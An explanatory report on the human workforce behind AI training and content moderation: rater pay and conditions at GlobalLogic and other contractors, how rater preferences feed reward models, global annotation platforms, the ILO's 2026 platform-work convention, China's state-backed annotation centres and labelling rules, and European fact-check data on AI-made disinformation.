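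Raters often have to pass a qualifying test before they start, and 53% of respondents earned nothing for the time it took. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the instructions were Google Docs that didn't cover the range of answers raters saw each day. A worker in Florida who checks facts in AI answers described three or four revisions in a row and hundreds of hours of wasted work.

Employers set an "average estimated time" for each type of task. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet one, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker on Google projects checks facts all day and gets five minutes per task. That may be enough to find the original footage and notice that B's article doesn't exist, but not to question the campaign or consult an audio specialist, as a professional fact-checker might. A Telus rater said that someone who spends ten minutes on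 a five-minute task is paid for five.

The rater scores each answer. One GlobalLogic worker judged factual accuracy, tone, grammar, punctuation and relevance. On some projects raters also mark hateful or dangerous text, and answer B could lose points for safety too because it falsely accuses a real person. Finally, the rater picks the better answer and sometimes rewrites it.

A rater may know nothing about the politician's country. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters without the "critical expertise" for a task to skip it, but since then it has encouraged them to rate the parts they understand. In this example, those parts might be grammar and tone, and answer B could do well on both.

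Other people check raters' work. Telus grades its raters every week on quality-control tasks, and GlobalLogic expected 97% accuracy. That figure probably measures how often a rater agrees with a reviewer, who can also be wrong. A business specialist on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said a reviewer without business knowledge had marked down one of their answers. Managers advised workers in that position to raise their average by doing more tasks, because appeals took too much labour.

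### From a preference to a trained model

If a rater rewrites answer A, the developer can add the new version to a set of examples for the model to imitate, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The choice between A and B feeds another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer. The usual version gives each answer a score, r, so that:

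probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 75 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(75/25), about 1.1. If the raters are short of time and only 40 choose A, the gap is ln(40/60), about −0.4, and the false answer gets the higher score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, so in the second case it learns to favor the polished falsehood.

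A reward model learns from a great many comparisons, so a habit that raters share affects it much more than any single comparison does. If raters without time to check tend to choose the more fluent answer, the reward model will learn to give fluent answers higher scores.

Google denies that its raters have this kind of influence. It told the Guardian, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That may be true of people who only compare finished products, such as two versions of a search page. It is harder to reconcile with the work of GlobalLogic raters who rewrote answers and drafted training instructions. If Google uses the scores to decide which version to release, raters still influence what the public sees.

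### GlobalLogic and its Google contract

Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, joined GlobalLogic in May 2023 as one of its first 25 "super raters", a grade for people with advanced degrees or professional experience. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that the company was hiring up to 20 people a week by that summer and then brought in staffing agencies to find more. GlobalLogic had 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, after laying off hundreds. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

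Generalist raters at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour. Super raters employed directly by the company earned $28 to $32, while those from outside agencies earned $18 to $22 for the same work, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which relays reporting by Wired. This fits Fraizer's account that agency workers earned about two thirds of their colleagues' wages.

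Raters worried constantly about deadlines. An agency worker on the project said that the man in charge of Google's rating projects had told staff to cut their times or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet secured the next project. One rater told the Guardian that she had to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone newly diagnosed with the disease reading them.

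On 21 January 2025, Levario and other union members sent all their colleagues a survey on pay and conditions through GlobalLogic's chat channels. Two weeks later the company banned the channels during working hours. In a recorded meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films and pets but said that money and days off weren't really "work-appropriate" subjects. Levario complained to Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, and GlobalLogic fired him the next working day. Fortune (2025) reported that the company told him he had broken the new policy. Union membership then tripled. GlobalLogic also fired Michael Bailey, a super rater who had shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private union chat.

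In September 2025 the company dismissed almost 250 people, after several of them complained about unequal pay and asked for better conditions, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who lost his job on 12 September, said the company wanted "docile annotators". Goreja, citing Wired, reports more than 200 layoffs in August, so the two counts may cover different or overlapping rounds.

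The firings of Levario and Bailey look like retaliation, because each came so soon after the man organised or complained. The motive for the mass layoff is less clear. GlobalLogic had been shrinking since the start of the year, and most of the 250 can't have led the campaign. Some of them feared they had trained AI systems that then took over their work. GlobalLogic declined to comment to AFP. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers and holds them to a code of conduct.

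The union's legal complaints have moved slowly. It filed charges in February and May 2025 with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles disputes over organising at private companies. The NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) lists allegations of retaliation and coercive rules, and that case was still open in December 2025. The NLRB also lists the other case, about dismissals, as open. Neither charge originally covered the September layoffs, which came later. Both name GlobalLogic and Hitachi, not Google, as the employers.

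A separate case could affect Google's responsibility for GlobalLogic's raters. On 8 April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled that Google and another contractor, Accenture Flex, jointly employ a group of writers and design analysts and must bargain with their union (Bloomberg Government, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*, 2026). Google will appeal (Smith, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). If the ruling survives, the raters could argue that Google controls their work in the same way, but they would have to prove it for their own contract. Even then, Google could move the work to another supplier, as it did with Appen.

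### What US data workers earn

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey covers a wider group than GlobalLogic's workers. Its 160 respondents named 28 employers. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year.

Unpaid waiting lowers workers' real hourly pay. Someone who earns $435 for 29 hours and spends another three unpaid hours waiting for tasks makes $13.59 an hour. With eight unpaid hours, that falls to $11.76. Most respondents weren't paid for waiting, and about a quarter waited more than eight hours a week. Of the 22 people who had worked out their own effective rate, 73% believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

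A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer. Most also saw disturbing material. Employers had asked 70% to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. Rachael Sawyer, who helped train Google's AI to filter out violent and abusive material, told Fraizer that she had refused to sign such a form. GlobalLogic let the matter drop, but her work didn't change.

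The sample probably leans towards people with grievances, because the union tested the questionnaire on its own members and then spread it through social media and worker networks. The figures also contain unexplained discrepancies, such as two different shares for independent contractors (19% and 23%). The low median is still believable, because it is close to the pay that named employers offer. For example, Telus pays Kirn Gill II, the search rater in Missouri, $14 an hour.

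Many respondents wanted to keep these jobs. They valued working from home, and 34% had a disability. Several said in interviews that illness or caring for relatives kept them from taking ordinary jobs. They complained mostly about pay, changing instructions and sudden suspensions, all of which a better contract could fix without moving the work.

### Platforms in Latin America and the Philippines

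Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who lives in Medellín, Colombia, labels data for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. To earn the American median of $15 an hour, she would have to finish a task every minute at the higher rate, or every 12 seconds at the lower one. AFP doesn't say how long her tasks take, so her hourly income is unknown.

| Worker | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Super raters on GlobalLogic's payroll | $28 to $32 an hour | Outlook Business |
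| Super raters from staffing agencies | $18 to $22 an hour | Outlook Business |
| Generalist raters at GlobalLogic | From $16 an hour | Fraizer |
| Median respondent in the US survey | $15 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Fuentes, on five platforms in Colombia | $0.05 to $0.25 a task | CTV News |

Harder tasks are only part of the reason for the gap. Silva notes that Fairwork surveyed platform workers around the world and found that people in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions even when they did the same tasks for the same client equally well or better.

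Looking for work can take much of the day. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes María, a mother of two in Caracas who starts at 4 a.m. to look for tasks on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform. If she logs on 15 minutes late, other workers may have taken them all. She keeps refreshing the page while looking after her child and her mother. A bad review can leave hours of work unpaid.

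Mushro surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America between May and August 2025, mainly through online worker communities. Half said they were paid only sometimes or rarely, and 71.4% had two or more jobs. The women's most common complaints were low pay, the lack of benefits and too few tasks. The study is very small, and some of its percentages come from even fewer answers, since 71.4% is not possible with 30 people but matches 10 out of 14. Mushro also has a position at Sapien AI, a company that hires annotators, which helps with access to workers but gives the author a stake in the industry. The study is useful for showing how annotators fit the work around unpaid care, but it is a much weaker measure of how often platforms fail to pay.

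The Philippine evidence is thinner. Silva cites a 2025 investigation by Equal Times in which Filipino workers said Scale AI paid them less than the legal minimum wage, without health insurance or paid leave. They were labelling data for Google's self-driving car division, so their pay is weak evidence of what people earn for rating a chatbot's answers in Tagalog. Scale AI told Silva that safeguards keep earnings at or above the local minimum. But AFP reports that Remotasks pays about one cent for some tasks that can take hours, which would fall below any minimum wage, so either one account is wrong or the safeguards don't cover every task.

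Workers can lose money they have already earned, including when they lose access to their accounts. Fuentes says one platform never paid her about $900 for three months' work after it updated its payroll software. A confidentiality agreement stops her from naming the platform. In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those earned nothing during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was locked out for three months until a friendly manager intervened. Another worker described a man who lost access to nearly $1,000 and waited two years to get his account back.

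Contracts can make it hard to challenge such decisions. According to Silva, Intercept Brasil found in 2024 that a platform used by Google required workers to give up the right to sue as a group. Few people would hire a lawyer over a few hundred dollars, so a ban on joint claims can prevent most legal disputes. Fairwork has scored four of the suppliers on Silva's list. Two guarantee the minimum wage, none guarantees a living wage, and only one protects workers' freedom to organise.

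### Specialists and the languages that pay

As chatbots improve, ordinary readers find fewer of their mistakes, so developers look for people who can judge answers in chemistry, mathematics or less common languages. Outlier has advertised work at $30 to $50 an hour for biologists, Malay speakers and people who can discuss computer code in Spanish. Surge AI, which owns the platform DataAnnotation, and Mercor also recruit people with professional skills. Anthropic, which works with Surge AI, told AFP that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour.

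Workers' earnings also depend on how many paid hours they get. At $40 an hour, a specialist needs about 11 paid hours a week to match the median US respondent's $435. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, shows why many don't get that many. Mindrift, a platform for "AI tutors", posted more than 5,770 adverts in 62 countries in about four months, with only 238 different job titles. By July 2025 its online community had 10,000 members. Some waited weeks or months for a task, and Mindrift doesn't pay for that time.

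Mindrift says its contributors usually work only a few hours a week, so it needs a large pool to be ready when a client wants, say, 50 cybersecurity experts. Researchers quoted in the investigation think platforms also build large pools to impress clients and investors. Both explanations can be true, and either way the workers bear the burden of staying available. A platform's membership is therefore a poor measure of how much checking it could do next week.

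Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who has interviewed data workers in 30 countries, doubts that there has been much of a shift. He says platforms have always had workers with master's degrees and doctorates, but gave them simple tasks such as labelling images. American evidence partly supports him. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited experts in specific areas of biology and then given them the same tasks as everyone else. The $50 adverts show that some clients pay for expertise, but nobody has published how many people earn that much, or for how many hours.

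Mindrift sets its rates by location, cost of living, language and expertise, so two people with the same language and skills can earn different amounts. Mushro writes that clients strongly prefer the Spanish of Spain, and that recordings of it can pay more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America. Mushro gives no source for the ratio, but someone inside an annotation company would be in a position to know the prices. If the ratio is typical, developers are paying most for a variety of Spanish that only a small minority of Spanish speakers use, and a model could end up worse at understanding a caller from Lima than one from Madrid.

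None of this gives a rate for Tagalog, Quechua or Guarani. Even a language with millions of speakers can attract little paid rating work if clients expect few paying customers among them.

### AI models that grade other models

At $16 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs $1.33 in wages. A language model can make the same comparison in seconds for far less. The developer gives it the question, both answers and written criteria, and uses its choice instead of the rater's. Anthropic described such a method in 2022. A model judged which answer was less harmful, while people still judged which was more helpful.

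For some tasks, developers can use a program instead of people or a model to judge a chatbot's answers. The program tests whether code runs or a sum is right, and the chatbot can practise on thousands of such problems. Mushro links falling demand for simple annotation to this change, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed in 2025 how far a model could get with reinforcement learning and a small amount of high-quality data.

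A question about the politician's confession has no such automatic test. An AI grader with a search tool could find the original footage faster than a hurried rater, without getting tired. But if the fake has spread to many websites, the grader may accept it for the same reason the chatbot did. Developers need people who speak each of the chatbot's languages to find out how often this happens. AI grading therefore probably reduces routine rating much more than it reduces the need for skilled people to check samples.

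The number of jobs AI has already replaced is unknown. In the US survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to do their own jobs, and 52% thought it would replace other workers. The GlobalLogic layoffs are consistent with these fears, but a supplier that lost work to a cheaper rival would also lay people off.

### The new international standard on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

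The ILO's 2026 convention on platform work covers freelancers such as Fuentes. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that under the treaty, a platform uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, online or in a particular place. The treaty covers both employees and self-employed workers. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the treaty addresses.

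It is less clear whether the treaty covers raters employed by GlobalLogic or Telus. An outsourcing firm whose software hands out tasks and flags slow workers might fit the definition of a platform, but a court could decide it is an ordinary employer. The treaty also covers intermediaries in a subcontracting chain between a platform and a worker, so a lawyer could instead argue that Google's rating system is the platform and GlobalLogic the intermediary. Governments and courts will have to settle this when they apply the treaty.

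For the workers it does cover, the protection is uneven.

| Problem | What the Convention provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay below the minimum wage | Employees must get at least the minimum | Governments only have to consider the same for the self-employed |
| Money owed but not paid | Platforms must pay in full and on time | Depends on what the law or contract says is due |
| Fewer tasks without explanation | A written explanation on request | Only for significant decisions made by automated systems |
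| A closed account | A review with "appropriate human involvement" | Only for automated decisions |
| A contract under foreign law | The law of the place of work should "preferably" apply | National law can say otherwise |

Fuentes could use the rule on full payment to claim her $900. Blessing, a Nigerian worker whose account Mindrift blocked with about $140 in it, asked which rule she had broken and never got an answer. Under the Convention, she could demand a review only if software had blocked her account. If a staff member had blocked it, she would have to rely on a separate rule against closing accounts on discriminatory or unlawful grounds.

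The largest gap for raters is unpaid waiting, which the articles on pay don't mention. The articles on pay, automated systems and account closures also don't cover confidentiality agreements, which Salim Wagner, Miceli and other researchers had asked the ILO to limit.

De Stefano reads several vague passages broadly. In his view, a "review" must involve a person who can reverse the decision, and "unlawful" grounds include arbitrary ones. He discloses that he advised the workers' side during the negotiations. Platforms will probably argue for narrower readings.

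The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), and none is yet known to have done so. The US and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained, according to The National Law Review. Littler, a US law firm that represents employers, considers American ratification unlikely in its briefing *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. But US platforms would have to follow the rules in any country that ratifies the treaty and writes them into its own law. If Colombia did so, an annotator in Medellín could demand a written explanation when an American platform's software cut off her tasks, while a rater in Texas would have no such right under the treaty.

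## China's state-backed annotation centres

In China, as in the United States and Kenya, technology companies and their suppliers decide where annotation work goes, but the Chinese government also chooses cities for the work, helps pay for it and uses it to create jobs in poor regions. Chinese companies seldom send annotation abroad, partly because of strict rules on exporting data. Companies such as Baidu, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent send it from the rich east coast to inland provinces and regions such as Guizhou, Shanxi and Xinjiang. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) calls this practice "inland-sourcing". The study is the best independent evidence on the system and draws on interviews with 192 people and visits to 11 sites between July 2019 and January 2024.

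### Seven cities, then 39

The National Data Administration chose the first seven cities to pilot data annotation in 2024: Shenyang, Baoding, Datong, Changsha, Chengdu, Hefei and Haikou, according to MLex's *Seven Chinese cities selected to pilot AI data annotation development* (2024). It added 32 more in August 2026, bringing the total to 39, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026).

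In January 2025, China's main economic planning agency, the NDRC, and three other government bodies published the national plan, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries*. It calls for the annotation industry to grow by more than 20% a year up to 2027. Three years of 20% growth would make it about 73% larger. But the plan gives no starting figure or method for measuring the industry's size, so outsiders can't check whether China has met the target.

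The latest official counts come from *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. In December, Xinhua had reported more than 100,000 such datasets, totalling over 890 petabytes (PB), in Gao Kang's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025). A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| Official figure | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "High-quality" datasets, whole country | Over 100,000 | About 120,000 |
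| Total size of these datasets | Over 890 PB | Over 1,565 PB |
| Material annotated in the first seven cities | Over 85 PB | Over 119 PB |

Xinhua also reported that the seven cities employ about 140,000 people in annotation. Jiangsu province has almost 19,000, and Guizhou had over 10,000 in December 2025. None of the seven cities is in either province, so the counts don't overlap. They total about 169,000 people, excluding Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

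Neither Xinhua report mentions an outside audit, and local officials have a reason to report high numbers. Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, an essay by one of the researchers who did the fieldwork with Xia, explains that inland governments can present these jobs as a political achievement. Petabytes are a poor measure of work. An hour of driving video takes up far more storage than a thousand chatbot answers, but the answers may take much longer to judge. The official counts also don't separate people who judge answers or posts from those who draw boxes around cars.

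### Who pays

Local governments pay much of the cost of the workplaces. In the typical deal that Wu and colleagues describe, a technology company pays no rent for at least three years while the government covers operating costs, and then gets five years of subsidies. At a centre in Guizhou, the local government also paid for a secure room where the company could watch staff handle confidential data. In Chongqing, a firm with more than 500 annotators got four floors of a skyscraper for free.

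Even with subsidies, a company's own centre often costs more than ordinary outsourcing. Companies accept the higher cost mainly because the data they label can reveal what they plan to develop next. One company also reported accuracy of 97% to 98% at its own centres, higher than at most of its contractors.

Public money also keeps workers available when orders are scarce. According to Sixth Tone, centres sent idle workers to government training sessions that were really basic labelling drills. Attendees got 50 yuan ($7) a day, and eligible workers could get up to 500 yuan more from poverty-relief funds. Sama's workers in Nairobi got nothing from the company while they waited for work. The Chinese subsidies are better for workers, but taxpayers help maintain a workforce that a private company needs only some of the time.

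The national plan offers tax relief and encourages local governments to help with costs through vouchers for data and computing power. It also promotes adding annotation to the services government agencies buy. The plan has no budget, so total public spending is unknown. In 2025 the National Data Administration and 26 ministries assigned 140 dataset projects. In October 2026 the Administration told officials from the 39 cities to find out which datasets users need and to judge the results by how well they work in practice, according to TMTPost's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会* (roughly, "National Data Administration holds meeting on annotation pilots"). This suggests the Administration is worried about cities producing data nobody uses.

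Most of the work Wu and colleagues saw still came from companies. The Chongqing firm worked for Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and the ride-hailing company Didi at the same time. In Datong, a data company backed by the carmaker GAC plans to employ more than 500 annotators, with help from the city's data bureau, according to SMM's *GAC-backed ONTIME DATA inaugurates data annotation base in Datong city*.

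### Who does the work and what they earn

Most of the annotators Wu and colleagues met were middle-aged women, people with disabilities or vocational school interns. At the Guizhou centre, the government asked the company to give priority to women with little education, middle-aged women and divorcees. The centre is in a community built for people the authorities had moved out of mountain villages. Many mothers there start work after dropping their children at school. Managers know when each mother's child finishes school, but they also tend to give simpler tasks to mothers with many duties at home.

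It isn't always clear who employs these workers. Wu and colleagues write in one passage that the local partner does and in another that the technology company hires them directly. Sixth Tone reports that the centre's legal representative was often the community's Party or neighbourhood secretary. A worker with a complaint about pay may therefore have to take it to the official who also handles local benefits.

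| Workers | Monthly pay in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at company-run inland centres, 2019 to 2024 | 1,500 (about $209), plus piece rates | Wu and colleagues |
| Student interns at one firm, 2023 | 3,000 to 4,000, before the school's cut | Rest of World |
| Basic annotators, 2026 | 3,000 to 4,000 | Mu |
| Average in job adverts for annotators and AI trainers, 2025 | 6,479 | Gao Tingting |
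| AI trainers in a Huawei advert, 2026 | 20,000 to 40,000 | Gao Tingting |

The figures for basic annotators come from Mu's (2026) report from Jiangsu, *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (roughly, "Clicking a mouse is no longer enough"). One worker there, Zhang Zhishuo, marks cars and pedestrians in road scans and earns between a few hundredths of a yuan and just over a tenth per box. At a tenth of a yuan, he would have to draw 35,000 boxes to earn 3,500 yuan, or one every 18 seconds, eight hours a day for 22 days. The advertised salaries come from Gao Tingting (2026), *有大厂开出月薪4万元 AI训练师到底是干什么的？* (roughly, "What do AI trainers actually do?"). They are what employers offer, and they leave out most people who are paid by the piece at home.

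*China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*, an investigation by Rest of World, reports what the students are paid. Chinese vocational students have to complete an internship to graduate. One manager said that 60% of his annotators were students who worked six days a week for more than six months, and that their schools took 600 to 1,000 yuan of their monthly pay, leaving them with 2,000 to 3,400 yuan. Another business owner guessed that interns made up 20% to 30% of all annotators in China. Managers in three regions said interns were cheaper and that companies didn't have to pay social security contributions for them.

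According to Rest of World, rules from January 2022 forbid schools to take such commissions or to give interns "simple, repetitive work", so some of these internships probably broke them. Baidu, a client of one of the firms in the investigation, said it was unaware of the situation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The managers were anonymous, but Wu and colleagues also found a factory in Guizhou in 2019 that employed only vocational interns.

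Freelancers have even less security. In *An AI job boom?*, a report on interviews with ten workers in China and Australia, Yang (2026) found that Chinese platforms often pay only after the work has been checked and approved. Chinese companies also recruit disabled people through local government schemes because these workers are less likely to quit. Workers in both countries described eye strain and back pain. The national plan includes a promise to protect the rights of annotation companies but sets no standards for workers' pay, hours or contracts.

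### Fewer simple tasks, more specialists

Software now does much of the work that brought jobs to these towns. According to Mu, an annotator used to need about five minutes to label an image but now spends one minute correcting the machine's labels. A company therefore needs only a fifth as many people for the same number of orders. A manager in Xuzhou, Jiangsu, estimated that software can replace about 85% of manual labelling in established fields such as self-driving cars. Another Xuzhou firm had more than 100 staff at its peak but now has just over 20 full-time employees.

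Initium Media's *教會機器認識蘋果之後，縣城「寶媽」被 AI 拋棄* (2026; roughly, "County-town mothers, abandoned by AI") reports that the poverty-relief projects that gave annotation work to women in central and western China are fading as the industry's needs change. But Gao Tingting cites figures from the recruitment site Zhaopin showing that job adverts for annotators and AI trainers rose by 30.3% in the first half of 2026. Both could be true if the new adverts are for graduates in large cities.

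Some inland centres now recruit graduates too. A Shanghai company's branch in Guizhou had 300 staff after half a year, works with more than ten colleges and planned to pass 1,000 employees in 2026, according to the state news site Huanqiu. In Jiangsu, a company manager said that clients at the top of the market want people with doctorates. Wang Jin, a computer scientist at Nantong University, expects that people will still judge which AI answer is more reliable. This work is closer to checking information than drawing boxes is, but there is no official figure for how many people do it.

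### Reviewers who judge both truth and politics

China has no equivalent of the EU rule that makes platforms publish their number of moderators for each language. The best-known figures are promises that companies made under pressure. In April 2018, after regulators had shut down one of ByteDance's apps, its founder, Zhang Yiming, promised to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The video platform Kuaishou advertised for 3,000 more that month, giving preference to members of the Communist Party and its Youth League. In 2022, after a reviewer in Wuhan died following a holiday shift, the video platform Bilibili promised to hire 1,000 more but denied that he had worked overtime. These are the companies' own figures and are too old to show how many reviewers they have today.

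Some moderation work is moving to smaller cities along with labelling, according to the University of Washington's *Friday Harbor周五港* (2026). It lists Chengdu, Datong and Urumqi among the places with data-service bases or training programmes.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to check both users' prompts and the model's output for illegal and politically sensitive material. An employee of a leading AI company told Wu and colleagues that the company had hired extra moderators to do this.

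The rules for annotators also combine accuracy with censorship. China issued the final version of its safety standard for annotation in April 2025. The draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology*, includes preventing disinformation in its idea of safety but also requires censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to the introduction to its English translation. An annotator might therefore mark down one answer because it is false and another because it is true but forbidden. If the training data contains only the scores, the model learns to avoid both. Where annotators score answers this way, an accuracy rate also measures how well they censor.

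If the fake confession video showed a Chinese official, a reviewer would probably remove it, but might also remove a genuine recording of the same confession.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Companies that provide AI tools must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, in many cases, add a visible or audible one. Platforms must check each upload and tell users what they find.

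| What the platform finds | What it must tell users |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader says it is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or fake a label. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, enforces them together with the ministry for industry and information technology, the police and the broadcasting regulator. It has also worked with a national standards committee on technical guidelines for labelling, according to *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird.

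The first two checks are easy to automate. The last one is harder because filming a screen with a phone produces a new file without the hidden label. Software can look for traces of AI, but it will flag some genuine videos and miss some fakes, so platforms need people to settle doubtful cases and handle complaints. The rules set no minimum number of reviewers.

A label also shows only how a video was made, not whether its message is true. An AI-generated cartoon about a real bribery case would need a label, but an old flood clip with a false date would not. Checking the date still takes a person or program that can find the original.

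### State rumour correction

The Cyberspace Administration's reporting centre launched a national rumour-correction platform with Xinhua in August 2018. It collects corrections from ministries, local governments and state media. The platform works well when the authorities know the answer and have no reason to hide it. If a post falsely claims that a dam has burst, for example, officials can check quickly and state media can spread the correction widely.

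Independent fact-checkers accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network have to show their sources, disclose their funding and apply the same standard to all sides, including the government. A state service is not independent when the disputed claim is about the state. Its correction may be a denial by the department accused in the rumour, and readers often can't check the evidence behind it.

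Police can also punish people whom the authorities accuse of spreading rumours. On 1 January 2020, police in Wuhan announced that they had taken action against eight people for spreading rumours about a pneumonia outbreak. Two days later the doctor Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, had to sign a police reprimand. The illness was Covid-19, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March, after Li had died of it. Independent fact-checkers can also mistake a true warning for a rumour, but they have no power to punish the person who gave it.

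### Minority languages

The official counts of annotators aren't broken down by language, and the national plan doesn't mention minority languages. Centres in Xinjiang may employ Uyghur speakers, but a centre's location doesn't show that its staff work on Uyghur text. Wu and colleagues mainly describe Chinese-language work.

The clearest account of how a Chinese platform handled minority languages comes from a former ByteDance employee, who spoke to the US news site Protocol in 2021. Reviewers who couldn't understand a livestream in a minority language or dialect would warn the speaker to switch to Mandarin and cut off the stream if the speaker refused. Reviewers had also asked for software to detect Uyghur and end those streams automatically, but the company decided against it, partly because it had too little Uyghur data to train the software. By this account, the company dealt with its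 lack of Uyghur-speaking reviewers by stopping people from speaking Uyghur, though the account comes from one person and is now several years old.

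## AI-generated content and AI answers outside English

Rules like China's can require AI companies to label what their tools produce, but people still have to settle the doubtful cases. The number of people needed depends on how much doubtful material arrives in each language and how long each item takes to check.

### Work divided by time

A simple ratio compares the work with the people available:

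load = (items that need a check × minutes per check) ÷ minutes checkers have

Below 1, checkers can get through everything. Above 1, they have to leave some items unchecked.

The Indian news site The Quint has six or seven fact-checkers, who publish around ninety stories a month. If each works 168 hours a month, together they have about 1,090 hours, or roughly 12 hours per story. They spend some of that time choosing claims and working on stories they drop, so the check itself takes less. If 120 claims a month deserved a story, the load would be 1.33 times the team's output, and the team would have to skip 30 claims.

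The time checkers have is the easiest term to estimate. The International Fact-Checking Network asks its members how many full-time employees they have, though not how many of them check claims. A check can take anywhere from a few seconds for a moderator to a day or more for a fact-checker. The number of items that need checking is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can list every false claim in circulation and people disagree about which ones deserve an answer.

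Published fact checks measure the work checkers finished, not how many claims were worth checking. If the number of claims worth checking in India rose tenfold, The Quint's team would still publish around ninety stories a month.

The load also differs by language, since a Polish checker with a free afternoon can't do much about a fake video in Kiswahili.

AI makes fakes easy to produce, so checkers have more items to check, and it can make each check slower. If someone altered a real interview, a checker can find the original and show the difference, but a fully generated scene has no original to find. AI can also reduce the work by speeding up translation and search.

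### AI-made fakes in European fact checks

The best regular figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), the EU-backed network of fact-checkers and researchers. Its coordinator explained in an interview published by the EESC, an EU advisory body, that EDMO sends its member organisations a monthly questionnaire about the false claims they dealt with. The network had 55 fact-checking members in the EU and Norway at the time. Usually 32 to 38 of them contribute to a monthly count.

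AI-generated material became prominent in these reports during 2025. The issue on the war between Israel and Iran said that AI-generated content was leading the false news for the first time, according to the list of headlines in BECID's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 60 is out*. October 2025 set a new record, which NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) puts at 210 of 1,722 fact checks, or 12%, so the share was probably lower in every month of 2024. The titles of the next two issues, EDMO's *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025) and *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026), both refer to further growth.

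The share has not risen steadily since then. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that it dropped in May 2026, then rose four points to 15% in June. That puts May at about 11%, slightly below the previous October.

The number of fact checks on AI-made content was the same in October and June.

| | October 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fact checks | 1,722 | 1,361 | −21% |
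| On AI-made or AI-altered content | 210 | 210 | None |
| On everything else | 1,512 | 1,151 | −24% |
| AI share | 12% | 15% | +3 points |

The share rose only because checkers published less about everything else. AI-made fakes may have taken up a fixed amount of work while the organisations had less time overall. That would fit the international survey in which more fact-checking organisations cut staff in 2025 than added staff. A change in which organisations contributed may also explain the rise. Both months had 32 contributors, but the Dutch site Nieuwscheckers took part in October and not in June. Totals also vary a lot from month to month. EDMO (2026) counted 1,633 fact checks in January from 34 organisations, while EDMO's *Rapport mensuel n° 57* (2026) counted 1,253 in February from 32.

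These figures measure the share of articles that fact-checkers chose to write about AI-made disinformation, although EDMO describes them as the share of disinformation made with AI. Checkers who find AI fakes interesting or easy to debunk will write about more of them. The count also gives every article the same weight. EDMO thinks the June increase probably came from a craze for AI-made videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. An article about one of those videos counts as much as an article about the doctored "proof" that Ukraine had staged attacks, which checkers dealt with in the same month.

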